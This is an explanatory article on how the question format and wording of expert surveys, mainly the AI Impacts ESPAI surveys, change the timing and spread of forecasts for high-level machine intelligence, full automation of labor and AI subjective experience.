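# How question format affects the spread of expert forecasts about AI

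## In what ways can experts be asked for an uncertain date?

Expert elicitation means asking knowledgeable people for numerical estimates of something they are unsure about. Researchers use it to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) because nobody can calculate from past records the year in which machines will be able to do every job. An expert will usually consider many years possible and some more likely than others. A survey has only a few questions to record these judgments, and the form of those questions is called the elicitation format.

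The question format seems to change experts' answers, although in principle it should affect only how much of their belief they reveal. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts put to machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, used two formats side by side and got results that don't match. This makes a published range of dates hard to interpret. Some of its width comes from each expert's own uncertainty, some from disagreement between experts, and some possibly from the questionnaire or the later statistical analysis.

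### One belief in four formats

Suppose an expert gives some AI milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50. Those are three points on the expert's cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability that the milestone has been reached by each year. If T is the waiting time in years, the CDF is F(t) = P(T ≤ t), and here F(5) = 0.10, F(20) = 0.50 and F(50) = 0.90. The curve can flatten but never fall, because a milestone reached by year 20 has also been reached by year 30.

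A quantile is found by reading the same curve in the other direction, from a probability to a number of years. This expert's 10% quantile is 5 years, the 50% quantile, or median, is 20 years, and the 90% quantile is 50 years.

To work out the answers in every format, we need a few more points on the curve. We assume it passes through 25% at 10 years, 70% at 30 years and 97% at 100 years, which leaves 3% for later dates and for "never".

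| Format | What the survey asks | What this expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability | In how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%? | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Fixed-year | What is the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years? | 25%, 50% and 90% |
| Interval | Between which two dates does the event fall with 80% probability, with 10% left on either side? | 5 to 50 years from now |
| Full-distribution | How much of 100% belongs in each bin: 0–5 years, 5–10, 10–20, 20–30, 30–50, 50–100, later or never? | 10, 15, 25, 20, 20, 7 and 3% |

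(For quantities other than dates, such as a benchmark score, the fixed-year format becomes the fixed-value format.)

All these answers can be read from one curve. Adding up the bins from the left gives running totals of 10, 25, 50, 70, 90 and 97%, which include the fixed-year answers. The fixed-probability answers are the dates at which the total reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, and the first and last of these dates are the ends of the interval. An expert is coherent if all their answers follow from a single set of probabilities, and a coherent expert would reveal the same curve whichever row of the table the survey used. If two formats produce clearly different curves from similar groups of people, at least one of the formats is affecting the answers.

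Without its last clause, the interval question would have many correct answers. If the probability on this expert's curve grows evenly between 30 and 50 years, it reaches 80% at 40 years, so "between now and 40 years from now" is also an 80% interval, and it is five years shorter.

### What each format leaves out

Three quantiles fix the middle of the curve but not the shape of its ends. Someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years might put the last 10% entirely in the decade after year 50, or entirely on "never". The 10% that falls within the first five years could be spread evenly across them or lie almost wholly in the coming year, and that difference matters a lot to anyone making plans.

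An interval also leaves the tails of the expert's distribution unspecified, and it doesn't give a median. An answer of "5 to 50 years" fits an expert whose median is 8 years and another whose median is 45.

In the fixed-year format, the list of years may stop before it reaches a forecaster's median. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 30% chance in 2018 that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. When the group later reconstructed its members' past medians in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it could only guess that this "maybe" meant a median of about 2070. In early 2020 Kokotajlo's figure was 40% by 2040, which the group read as a median of about 2050.

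One simple way to extend the curve is to assume the same chance of arrival in every remaining year. A 30% chance over the 22 years from 2018 then works out to about 1.6% a year, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% around 2061, nine years before the group's reading. Both dates are consistent with the answer, which stopped at 2040, because any later date depends on how the analyst extends the curve. Under the same constant-chance assumption, the 2020 answer gives a median of about 2047.

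A list of dates can leave out the far tail of a forecast even when it extends past the median. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes forecasts for the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's computer model, run with Halstead's settings, gave a 70% chance of this by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought that was too confident and lowered the numbers to 60% and 80%. This widened the distribution, but the new numbers don't show by how much. The 90% quantile had been a little after January 2035, and now it could be 2040 or 2090.

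The full-distribution format leaves out the least but requires more work from the expert. It still doesn't show how the expert would spread probability within each bin, and "later or never" combines two quite different opinions.

Newspapers tend to print a single year, and it is not always clear which statistic it represents. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the modal year, the single year in which an event is most likely to happen, from the median arrival date. The two can be far apart when the distribution is lopsided. The invented expert's most likely years are the sixth to the tenth, at 3% each, but the median is 20 years away. According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers compared its old modal year with a later forecast based on medians, so part of the change of mind they reported was a difference between the two statistics.

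### Three things called "spread"

Individual width is how wide one expert's distribution is, for example the distance between its 10% and 90% quantiles. Disagreement is how far apart experts' answers are, for example the distance between their medians. Aggregate width is the width of the distribution produced by combining many experts' forecasts into one. Reports on AI timelines often use "uncertainty" for any of these three.

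This can mislead badly, as an example with two panels of three experts shows. In the first panel, one expert expects the milestone in 5 years, another in 20 and the third in 50. Each is very sure, with 10% and 90% points only a year either side of the expected date. In the second panel, all three experts hold the broad curve described above. Each panel's combined forecast is the average of its members' probabilities for each year.

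| Panel | Each expert's 10–90% range | Experts' medians | Combined 10–90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, but in disagreement | 2 years wide | 5, 20 and 50 years | about 5 to 50 years |
| Unsure, but in agreement | 45 years wide | 20, 20 and 20 years | 5 to 50 years |

The combined forecasts even have the same median, 20 years. But in the first panel at least two people must be badly mistaken, and it would be worth finding out why they disagree. In the second, the experts agree and are all waiting for evidence. A reader who sees only the combined range can't tell which panel produced it.

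A median alone does not show how uncertain a forecaster is. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave personal quantiles for the Automated Coder: 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. These span more than 57 years, even though Lifland works on the question full time and had just helped build a detailed model of it. With Lifland's settings, the model's own 90% point was 2062. Lifland moved it later by judgment, having already moved the median later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Kokotajlo widened the model's output in both directions, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still not exist in 2050.

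In January 2026 the two men's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, were December 2030 and January 2035. A survey that asked only for their medians would have recorded a gap of four years, and its readers might have concluded that the date was fairly well known. The four years and the 57 are not strictly comparable, because AGI and the Automated Coder are different milestones, but the contrast is far too large for that to explain it.

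Headline figures from larger surveys leave out even more information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sums up the latest large survey of AI researchers with a single year, 2047, for machines that outperform humans at every task. Readers can't tell from that year how unsure a typical respondent was or how much the respondents disagreed.

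The AI Futures ranges have since moved considerably. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that all of them now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. That range seems to reflect disagreement between authors about the probability for one fixed year, rather than how unsure each author is about the date. An author who gives 35% could have a median of 2029 or 2045.

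### Years, ratios and "never"

Even individual width can be measured in years or as a ratio. The invented expert's range runs from 5 to 50 years, so it is 45 years wide, and its far end is 10 times as distant as its near end. A second expert who answers 1, 4 and 10 years has a range only 9 years wide, but the ratio is still 10, because the forecast is the same curve squeezed to a fifth of its length. The second expert is much surer if width is measured in years, but if it is measured as a ratio, the two are equally unsure and the second expects everything sooner.

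Whether spread is measured in years or as a ratio can change how experts rank. At the end of 2025, Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder were about 1.5 and 59 years away. That range is about a quarter wider than the invented expert's when measured in years, but four times as wide when measured as a ratio, at nearly 40 to 1.

Ratios have a drawback, which is that they depend on today's date. Had Lifland left those two dates alone until January 2027, the waiting times would have been 0.5 and 58 years and the ratio would have jumped to 116, with no change of opinion at all. (A careful forecaster would revise the near date as the months passed without the event, but published forecasts often sit unrevised for a year or more.)

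The same issue came up in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, this time about disagreement between forecasters. A reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI had not drawn closer, and that by the ratio of time remaining they had been growing apart for a couple of years. Lifland objected that if one median were a day away and the other ten days away, the ratio would be large but the practical implications almost identical. Lifland was not satisfied with the difference in years either, since a one-year gap matters more when the event is close than when it is a decade off. Lifland wanted a measure between the two but did not propose a formula. When comparing how unsure people are, it is probably sensible to give both measures, or better, the quantiles themselves.

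If an expert thinks there is a 15% chance that the milestone will never arrive, their cumulative curve levels off at 85%, so there is no year by which the probability reaches 90%. A survey in the fixed-probability format still asks for that year. The expert can write "never", leave a blank or make up a very distant date, and the analyst must decide how to treat the answer. Dropping these experts makes the group's forecasts look more certain and earlier than they are. A made-up answer such as the year 10,000 badly distorts the mean date but has little effect on the median across respondents. Fixed-year questions avoid the problem because an expert can give the probability of arrival by 2050 even if the milestone may never arrive. Bins also avoid it, provided that one of them is for "never".

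What people mean by "never" also depends partly on what they assume about politics. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in August 2026 that they had not been clear on this. Their documentation implied that they allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention, but some of them were explicitly assuming no such delays. Their forecasts are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Two experts who agree about the technology could give quite different upper tails if only one of them includes the chance that governments halt development.

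### When a range is too narrow

Whether a range is too wide or too narrow depends on the expert's accuracy. An astronomer can rightly date an eclipse to the second. An economist who allows ten percentage points either way on next year's growth in a country at war may still be overconfident. Overprecision means stating distributions too narrow for one's accuracy, so that the truth falls outside them too often.

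Researchers detect it by asking people for many intervals about quantities whose true values can be looked up, then calculating the hit rate, which is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If someone gives 80% intervals for fifty quantities and only 25 contain the true value, the hit rate is 50% instead of near 80%, so the intervals were too narrow. The test needs a reasonably large number of questions. With only ten, a person whose 80% intervals are exactly as wide as they should be will still get six or fewer hits about one time in eight. A good hit rate also doesn't prove good judgment, since anybody can reach 80% by giving eight absurdly wide intervals and two absurdly narrow ones.

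Such a count isn't possible for human-level AI, which will arrive once or not at all. It may take 50 years to find out whether an expert who said "5 to 50 years" was right. Asking a thousand experts helps less than it would if their intervals were tested against separate events. With only one outcome, hundreds of them would be wrong together after an unexpected breakthrough, or right together by luck. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's basic weaknesses. With no record to check against, Halstead had to rely on judgment in deciding that 70% and 90% were too confident.

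Forecasts of intermediate quantities can be checked sooner, which gives some evidence about whether a forecaster's distributions are too narrow. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions put less than 4% on AI speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues derived a factor of 1.7 from a report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. A well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome this unlikely less than once in 25 forecasts. This is a reason to suspect that the distribution was too narrow or in the wrong place, but it is only one case, and the 1.7 is itself an estimate. METR thought progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

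## Do AI researchers answer differently when years are fixed instead of probabilities?

A single survey can show whether the question format changes AI researchers' answers, though it may take decades to find out whether their ranges are too narrow. The organisers divide the respondents at random, ask one half for dates and the other half for probabilities, and compare the results. With several hundred people in each half, differences in background and temperament mostly even out, so a large gap between the halves must come from the format.

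Four surveys, in 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, compared the two formats for forecasts of human-level AI. In all four, researchers given fixed probabilities expected it sooner than those given fixed years. In 2023 the gap was a factor of two. The format's effect on the width of the forecasts is less clear. The fixed-year answers are more spread out when measured in years, but apparently not when measured as a ratio. The pattern was almost the opposite in a survey about consciousness in AI, where the two formats gave forecasts with similar middles but different widths.

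### Earlier dates with fixed probabilities

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 replied. The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

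A regression estimated the effect of the format on the logarithm of the number of years until each respondent's 50% date, holding constant the respondent's gender, seniority, citations and region of first degree. The coefficient for the fixed-probability format was −0.34 (p = 0.044). Because the outcome is a logarithm, this corresponds to multiplying the number of years by e^−0.34, or about 0.71, so the fixed-probability dates were about 29% closer. Someone who would have said 50 years in the fixed-years format would say about 36 in the fixed-probability format.

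This estimate is imprecise, and its standard error of 0.17 is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 1% to nearly half. It is more convincing because Grace and colleagues saw format effects in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. In 2016, format mattered much less than where respondents had studied. In the same regression, those with a first degree from North America expected HLMI to take nearly three times as long as those with a first degree from Asia did.

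*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed the next survey, which 289 authors at the same two conferences answered in late 2019. The survey asked a slightly easier question, which was when machines will collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.57. The paper describes this as timelines "57% shorter", which treats the coefficient as a percentage. But e^−0.57 is also about 0.57, so the dates were 57% as far away, or 43% closer.

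Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites this regression to mention that none of its significant results survives a Holm correction. This correction adjusts for the fact that, when researchers test many factors at once, some will look significant by chance. The warning seems to me less serious for the question format than for the other factors.

 2016 had already shown the same effect in the same direction, and it was the strongest result in the 2019 table.

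The 2019 project also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Forty-nine of them answered the HLMI question again in the same format as before, 27 with fixed probabilities and 22 with fixed years. In 2019 the median fixed-probability respondent put the 50% date 40 years away. When asked about the same 40-year period, the median fixed-year respondent gave a 10% chance. That is a large difference, though both groups were small.

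Whether researchers seemed to have become more doubtful about HLMI between 2016 and 2019 depended on the question format. In the fixed-year group, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, and the change in that group's answers was statistically significant (p = 0.03). In the fixed-probability group, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI went from 47 years away to 40, and the change was not significant on the same test (p = 0.86).

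*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports by far the largest comparison. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, of whom 1,714 answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Each respondent received one randomly chosen format for the whole questionnaire. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the fixed-probability group and after 34 years in the fixed-year group. According to the paper, fixed years also produced later dates in the 2022 survey.

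The 17-year gap between the two formats is large by the standards of this survey. The survey's most prominent finding was that the combined 50% date for HLMI had moved 13 years earlier since 2022, from 2060 to 2047. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. The choice of format therefore made more difference than a year of rapid progress in AI or the respondents' region. The progress still affected forecasts, since even the format that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

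Sarma and colleagues sum up this survey with the year 2047, which gives equal weight to both formats. The forecasts reached 50% in about 2040 for one half of the sample and in about 2057 for the other.

The estimated reductions of 29%, 43% and 50% are only weak evidence that the effect is growing. The first two come from regressions on individual answers and have wide, overlapping margins of error. The third comes from comparing two combined curves, without adjusting for anything else.

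The gap also appears in questions about automating a single job. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and gives the example of retail salespeople, for whom the median fixed-year forecast would have been among the slowest in the fixed-probability group. The median fixed-year respondent gave a 50% chance of automation by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probability group put their 50% date in 2043 or earlier. For 2073, the median fixed-year answer was 90%, and more than 85% of the other group named an earlier date for that probability.

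### An exception for nearer milestones

The 2016 and 2019 surveys also asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a song that reaches the US Top 40. Zhang and colleagues print the median answers in each format, some of which can be compared without curve fitting. In 2016, for example, the median fixed-probability answer gave the Top 40 song a 50% chance within 10 years. The median fixed-year answer for the same period was 28%, so the fixed-year group expected the milestone later.

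The table counts every median 50% or 90% date that fell exactly on one of the years in the fixed-year questions.

| Survey | Years in the fixed-year questions | Fixed-year group slower | No difference | Fixed-year group faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10, 20 and 50 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 2019 | 1, 5 and 10 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

The 2016 milestones follow the usual pattern, but the 2019 ones do not. For a history essay good enough for a high grade in college, the median fixed-probability respondent in 2019 expected a 50% chance to be reached in 10 years, while the median fixed-year respondent gave an 85% chance within 10 years. Laundry shows a similar reversal, with fixed-year respondents giving a median 80% chance at 10 years and fixed-probability respondents putting the 50% point there.

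These counts are rough because each median comes from only 11 to 29 people, and some milestones appear twice, once for each probability. The 2019 survey also asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible, although that change applied to both formats. The most obvious difference between the surveys is that the last listed year moved from 50 years away to 10. Respondents may take the listed years as a hint about which dates are reasonable, which would be an effect of the answer scale rather than the format itself. The finding that fixed years produce later dates is well supported for distant events with distant years on the list, but doubtful for near events.

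### Comparing surveys that used only one format

Many surveys of AI experts have used a single format. Müller and Bostrom's, published in 2016, used fixed probabilities, as did other surveys of the period. According to Grace and colleagues, psychologists who study forecasting have used fixed-year questions instead.

The difference between Müller and Bostrom's dates and the combined dates from AI Impacts' later surveys is not reliable evidence that opinions changed. Half of the later respondents were given fixed years, a format that produces later dates. The definitions also differ. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which should arrive before one that beats people at every task. Both differences make the older survey's dates earlier, even if opinions had not changed. Using only the fixed-probability half of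 the later surveys would remove the difference in format but not the difference in definition.

Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys since 1972 that had asked when human-level AI would arrive. Most of the combined dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but after 2016 they moved later, with most between 2040 and 2070. The 2016 survey was also the first to average answers from the two question formats. Some of the shift may come from that change, but the dates alone don't show how much.

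### Wider in years, but not as a ratio

If fixed years make forecasts later, they could also make them wider. The raw answers from 2023 give some evidence. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years in its fixed-year format. Other respondents answered a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put FAOL much later than HLMI, though the two sound like nearly the same event. The longest fixed period for FAOL was 50 years instead of 40.

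The table gives the median answers from Adamczewski's reanalysis. The brackets hold the 15th and 85th percentiles, so 70% of respondents fell between them.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0 to 50%) | 0% (0 to 10%) |
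| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4 to 75%) | 2% (0 to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% (10 to 95%) | 10% (0 to 60%) |

A few gigantic answers make the means useless here: the mean time until a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

A median number of years can be compared with a median probability because the two describe the same curve. If half of a group put their 50% date 20 years away or sooner, then half of the group give a chance of at least 50% within 20 years. Adamczewski uses this property to combine forecasts, since taking the median of either the years or the probabilities gives the same result. If the format made no difference, the top and bottom halves of the table would fit one curve.

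AI researchers do answer differently about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when years are fixed. When probabilities were fixed, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, with 20 years for a 50% chance. If the format made no difference, the fixed-year group's median chance of HLMI within 20 years would also be 50%, but it was 30%.

The gap between the 10% and 50% dates is one measure of a forecast's width. With fixed probabilities, the median forecast reaches 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years, a gap of 15 years. With fixed years, it reaches 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years, a gap of 30 years. The second forecast is twice as wide in years, but the two are equally wide as a ratio, since the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date in both.

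The fixed-year answers look like the fixed-probability answers with every date about twice as far off. A fixed delay would not fit, because the 10% date moved by 5 years and the 50% date by 20. The remaining fixed-year answer, a 30% chance within 20 years, fits doubling reasonably well. The fixed-probability group didn't give a 30% date, but a line between their 10% and 50% dates puts it at 10 years on a logarithmic time scale or 12.5 years on an ordinary one, so 20 years is 1.6 to 2 times as far off.

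The factor of four is less exact than it appears. Respondents like round numbers, so medians of 5, 10, 20 and 40 years could easily obscure a moderate difference in relative width. A uniform stretch would also put the fixed-year group's 90% date at 100 years, but the questions stopped at 40, so the upper halves can't be compared.

More importantly, each median comes from a separate question, so together they may not describe any one expert. Suppose three people give 10% and 50% dates of 2 and 20 years, 5 and 50 years, and 10 and 12 years. The median dates are 5 and 20 years, a ratio of 4. But the individual ratios are 10, 10 and 1.2, so nobody's forecast has the width that the medians suggest. The calculation shows that the median curve keeps its relative width from one format to the other, but this is only indirect evidence of how sure individual researchers are.

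Even this calculation is impossible for FAOL, because the fixed-year medians are 0%, 2% and 10%, while the fixed-probability answers start at 10%. The two formats can be compared only at 10%, which is reached in 40 years with fixed probabilities and 50 with fixed years. That is a stretch of 1.25, noticeably less than for HLMI.

Most of the fixed-year curve for FAOL must therefore come from assumptions. If it had the same shape as the fixed-probability curve, where the 50% date is 1.75 times as far away as the 10% date, it would reach 50% after about 88 years. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, it would take about 330 years to reach 50%. The survey's answers don't show which figure is right, but the fixed-year group supplied half of the published FAOL forecast, which reaches 50% in 2116.

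The comparison between FAOL and HLMI also depends on how width is measured. In the fixed-probability answers, the gap between the 10% and 90% dates is 60 years for FAOL and 45 for HLMI, which makes researchers seem less sure about FAOL. But the 90% date is only 2.5 times as far away as the 10% date for FAOL, compared with 10 times for HLMI, which makes them seem more sure about FAOL.

### Disagreement in each format

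Researchers disagree widely in both formats. With fixed probabilities, the middle 70% of respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within anywhere from 7 to 50 years. With fixed years, the middle 70% gave HLMI a 10% to 95% chance of arriving within 40 years, which covers most of the scale.

Years and percentage points are not directly comparable, but the reasoning used for the medians also applies to other percentiles. If 15% of a group put their 50% date within 7 years, then 15% give at least a 50% chance within 7 years. This makes it possible to match the earliest and latest HLMI forecasts across the two question formats.

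| Part of the group | Probability reached | Fixed-probability format | Fixed-year format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 15% | 50% | within 7 years | within 10 years |
| Median | 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| Median | 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| Slowest 15% | 10% | 20 years or later | 40 years or later |

Disagreement seems to grow as forecasts get longer. At the 10% level, the respondents who expect the slowest progress give times starting at four times the median in both formats. At the 50% level, the median is nearly three times the longest time given by those who expect the fastest progress when probabilities are fixed, and four times when years are fixed. Relative disagreement is therefore somewhat larger with fixed years at the 50% level. The gap in years is about twice as large with fixed years in both comparisons.

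Disagreement about full automation of labor (FAOL) is harder to measure with fixed years because so many people answered zero. At least half gave it a 0% chance within 10 years, and at least 15% gave it a 0% chance within 50. A researcher who expects FAOL in 60 years and one who expects it in 6,000 could both enter 0% for every year. Their answers would differ if they were instead asked when the probability will reach a fixed level. When asked for the date with a 50% chance, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers between 20 and 200 years away.

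### Agreement on the middle, but not on the width

A survey on a different subject suggests that effects other than stretching are possible. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public when an AI system would first have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. Some respondents gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others gave the chance that it would happen by 2024, 2034 and 2100.

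The 50% date did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.88), but the rest of the forecast differed considerably. The median researcher in the fixed-probability group named 2030, 2050 and 2100, with 2100 as the date for a 90% chance. The median researcher in the fixed-year group gave 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and only 70% for 2100.

To compare whole forecasts, the authors fitted a curve to each person's three answers. The table shows the average of the researchers' curves.

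| Year | Average chance, fixed dates | Average chance, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% |
| 2200 | 76% | 90% |

The curves cross near 2050, and the fixed-date curve is much flatter. Interpolated between the published years, the fixed-date curve rises from 25% to 75% between about 2028 and 2189, which is some 160 years. The fixed-probability curve does so between about 2034 and 2095, which is some 60 years. The fixed-date forecast is also wider relative to its distance from 2024, since its 75% year is about 40 times as far away as its 25% year, compared with about seven times for fixed probabilities. The public's average answers followed the same pattern, rising from 22% by 2025 to 64% by 2100 with fixed dates, and from 5% to 78% with fixed probabilities.

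These ranges are aggregate widths, so they include disagreement between researchers. The medians of the fitted curves also differ between formats, so averaging doesn't explain the whole difference. For researchers, the median probability by 2034 is 30% with fixed dates and 12% with fixed probabilities. By 2100, the figures are 71% and 90%, respectively.

Some of the difference probably comes from details of this survey. Respondents in the fixed-probability format could not answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues say may have made their forecasts earlier and less reliable. This restriction was serious because, when asked separately, researchers gave an average chance of 29% (median 10%) that AI would never have subjective experience. For anyone who put that chance above 10%, there was no year by which AI would be 90% likely to have it.

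The fixed-date group had to estimate the probability that AI already had subjective experience. Their median answer was 1%, but a quarter of them said 10% or more, which brought the average to 12%. This question doesn't arise for HLMI, because nobody in 2023 could seriously believe that machines already did every task better than people. This may be one reason fixed dates raised the early part of the forecast for subjective experience but lowered it for HLMI.

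### What individual answers could show

A direct test of the width of individual forecasts would compare how far apart each person's dates are in the two formats. The percentiles for HLMI and FAOL summarise one question at a time, and the average curves for subjective experience combine many people, so neither can replace this comparison.

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to the 2023 survey, so researchers can attempt the test. For the fixed-probability group, they can simply divide each person's 90% date by their 10% date. The fixed-year group is harder because half of them gave HLMI a chance of 50% or less within 40 years, the longest period they were asked about. Their 90% dates would therefore depend on the curve the analyst chose.

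Estimating the number of years between the 10% and 50% dates would take less guesswork, but only for respondents who gave a probability of at least 50% by year 40. These are the half of the fixed-year group with the earlier forecasts, so comparing them with everyone in the fixed-probability group would lose the benefit of random assignment. A new survey could avoid the problem by adding later years to the fixed-year questions, or by asking the same people in both formats some weeks apart.

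## How large are the effects of wording and answer scale?

In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities doubled the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap was even larger between two questions that seem to describe the same event. With both formats combined, the forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047, 24 years after the survey, but a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) only in 2116, a wait of 93 years, or nearly four times as long.

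### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group when it would be possible to build machines that do the work of any occupation better than people and at lower cost. Both questions were about feasibility rather than adoption, and both excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

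The gap appeared in all three surveys that AI Impacts ran.

| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 |

At the 50% level, the 2023 gap is the smallest of the three in years (69) but the largest as a ratio of waiting times (3.9, compared with 2.7 in 2016 and 3.7 in 2022).

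One possible cause is that researchers see a real difference between tasks and occupations. They may have taken a "task" to be short and self-contained, and an "occupation" to include years of judgment and responsibility for the result. The forecasts for two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, fit this reading, because both are later than the forecast for HLMI. Under the literal definitions, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation is made up of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

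However, the forecast for one single task, solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, also falls later than HLMI. The distinction between tasks and occupations can't explain that. Perhaps people who read "every task" think of typical tasks and don't search for the hardest one. (Only around 250 people answered each task question, so the order of two nearby dates could also be chance.)

Another possible explanation for the gap is an instruction, given only before the HLMI question, to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". People asked about FAOL could allow for wars or economic collapse. With fixed probabilities, the median answers gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years, and therefore at least 50% within 40, but gave FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years. If the events are the same and disruption is the only difference, respondents would have to see at least an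 80% chance of a disruption that stops automation for the whole 40 years to bring a chance of at least 50% down to 10%. The instruction may account for some of the gap, but probably not much.

The questions that came before FAOL are a more plausible cause. Respondents first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Having done so, they could hardly give FAOL an earlier date. The HLMI group was not asked to think about which work would be hardest to automate.

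The changes between 2022 and 2023 are consistent with this explanation. Among people who answered with fixed probabilities, the average 50% date, after trimming extreme answers, moved about 38 years earlier for FAOL and 32 years earlier for the last occupation, but only 12 years earlier for HLMI. This is weak evidence, since distant dates tend to move by more years anyway. The explanation also can't account for why respondents gave later dates for surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, because they dated those occupations before naming the last one. A survey could settle this by asking some people the FAOL question without the earlier questions, and others with the instruction about disruption.

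Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They would call it a framing effect to the extent that the two questions refer to the same event, but they allow that respondents may see the events as less closely connected. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) treats the gap as a clear case of biased wording. One of that survey's authors replied that people can reasonably dispute whether all tasks amount to all occupations. Part of the dispute is about the term "framing effect". In psychology it seems to mean a change in answers when the same information is put positively or negatively, according to a commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), and the two questions don't differ in that way.

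Adamczewski combines the dates from the task and occupation questions in one summary, whereas earlier summary plots used only the task question (HLMI). Combining them makes sense if both questions measure the same belief imperfectly, but the summary then includes a gap between the two dates that may come from the questionnaire.

Some evidence supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level performance, and extrapolated that rate of progress in a straight line. The median subfield would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. Still, half the subfields reaching human level is a much weaker condition than machines being able to do every task.

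### Percentages or odds

Changing the answer scale can have a far larger effect, at least on people who aren't experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) introduced the tournament report, which also covers a survey of 912 college graduates. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to a post the institute wrote with Bridget Williams.

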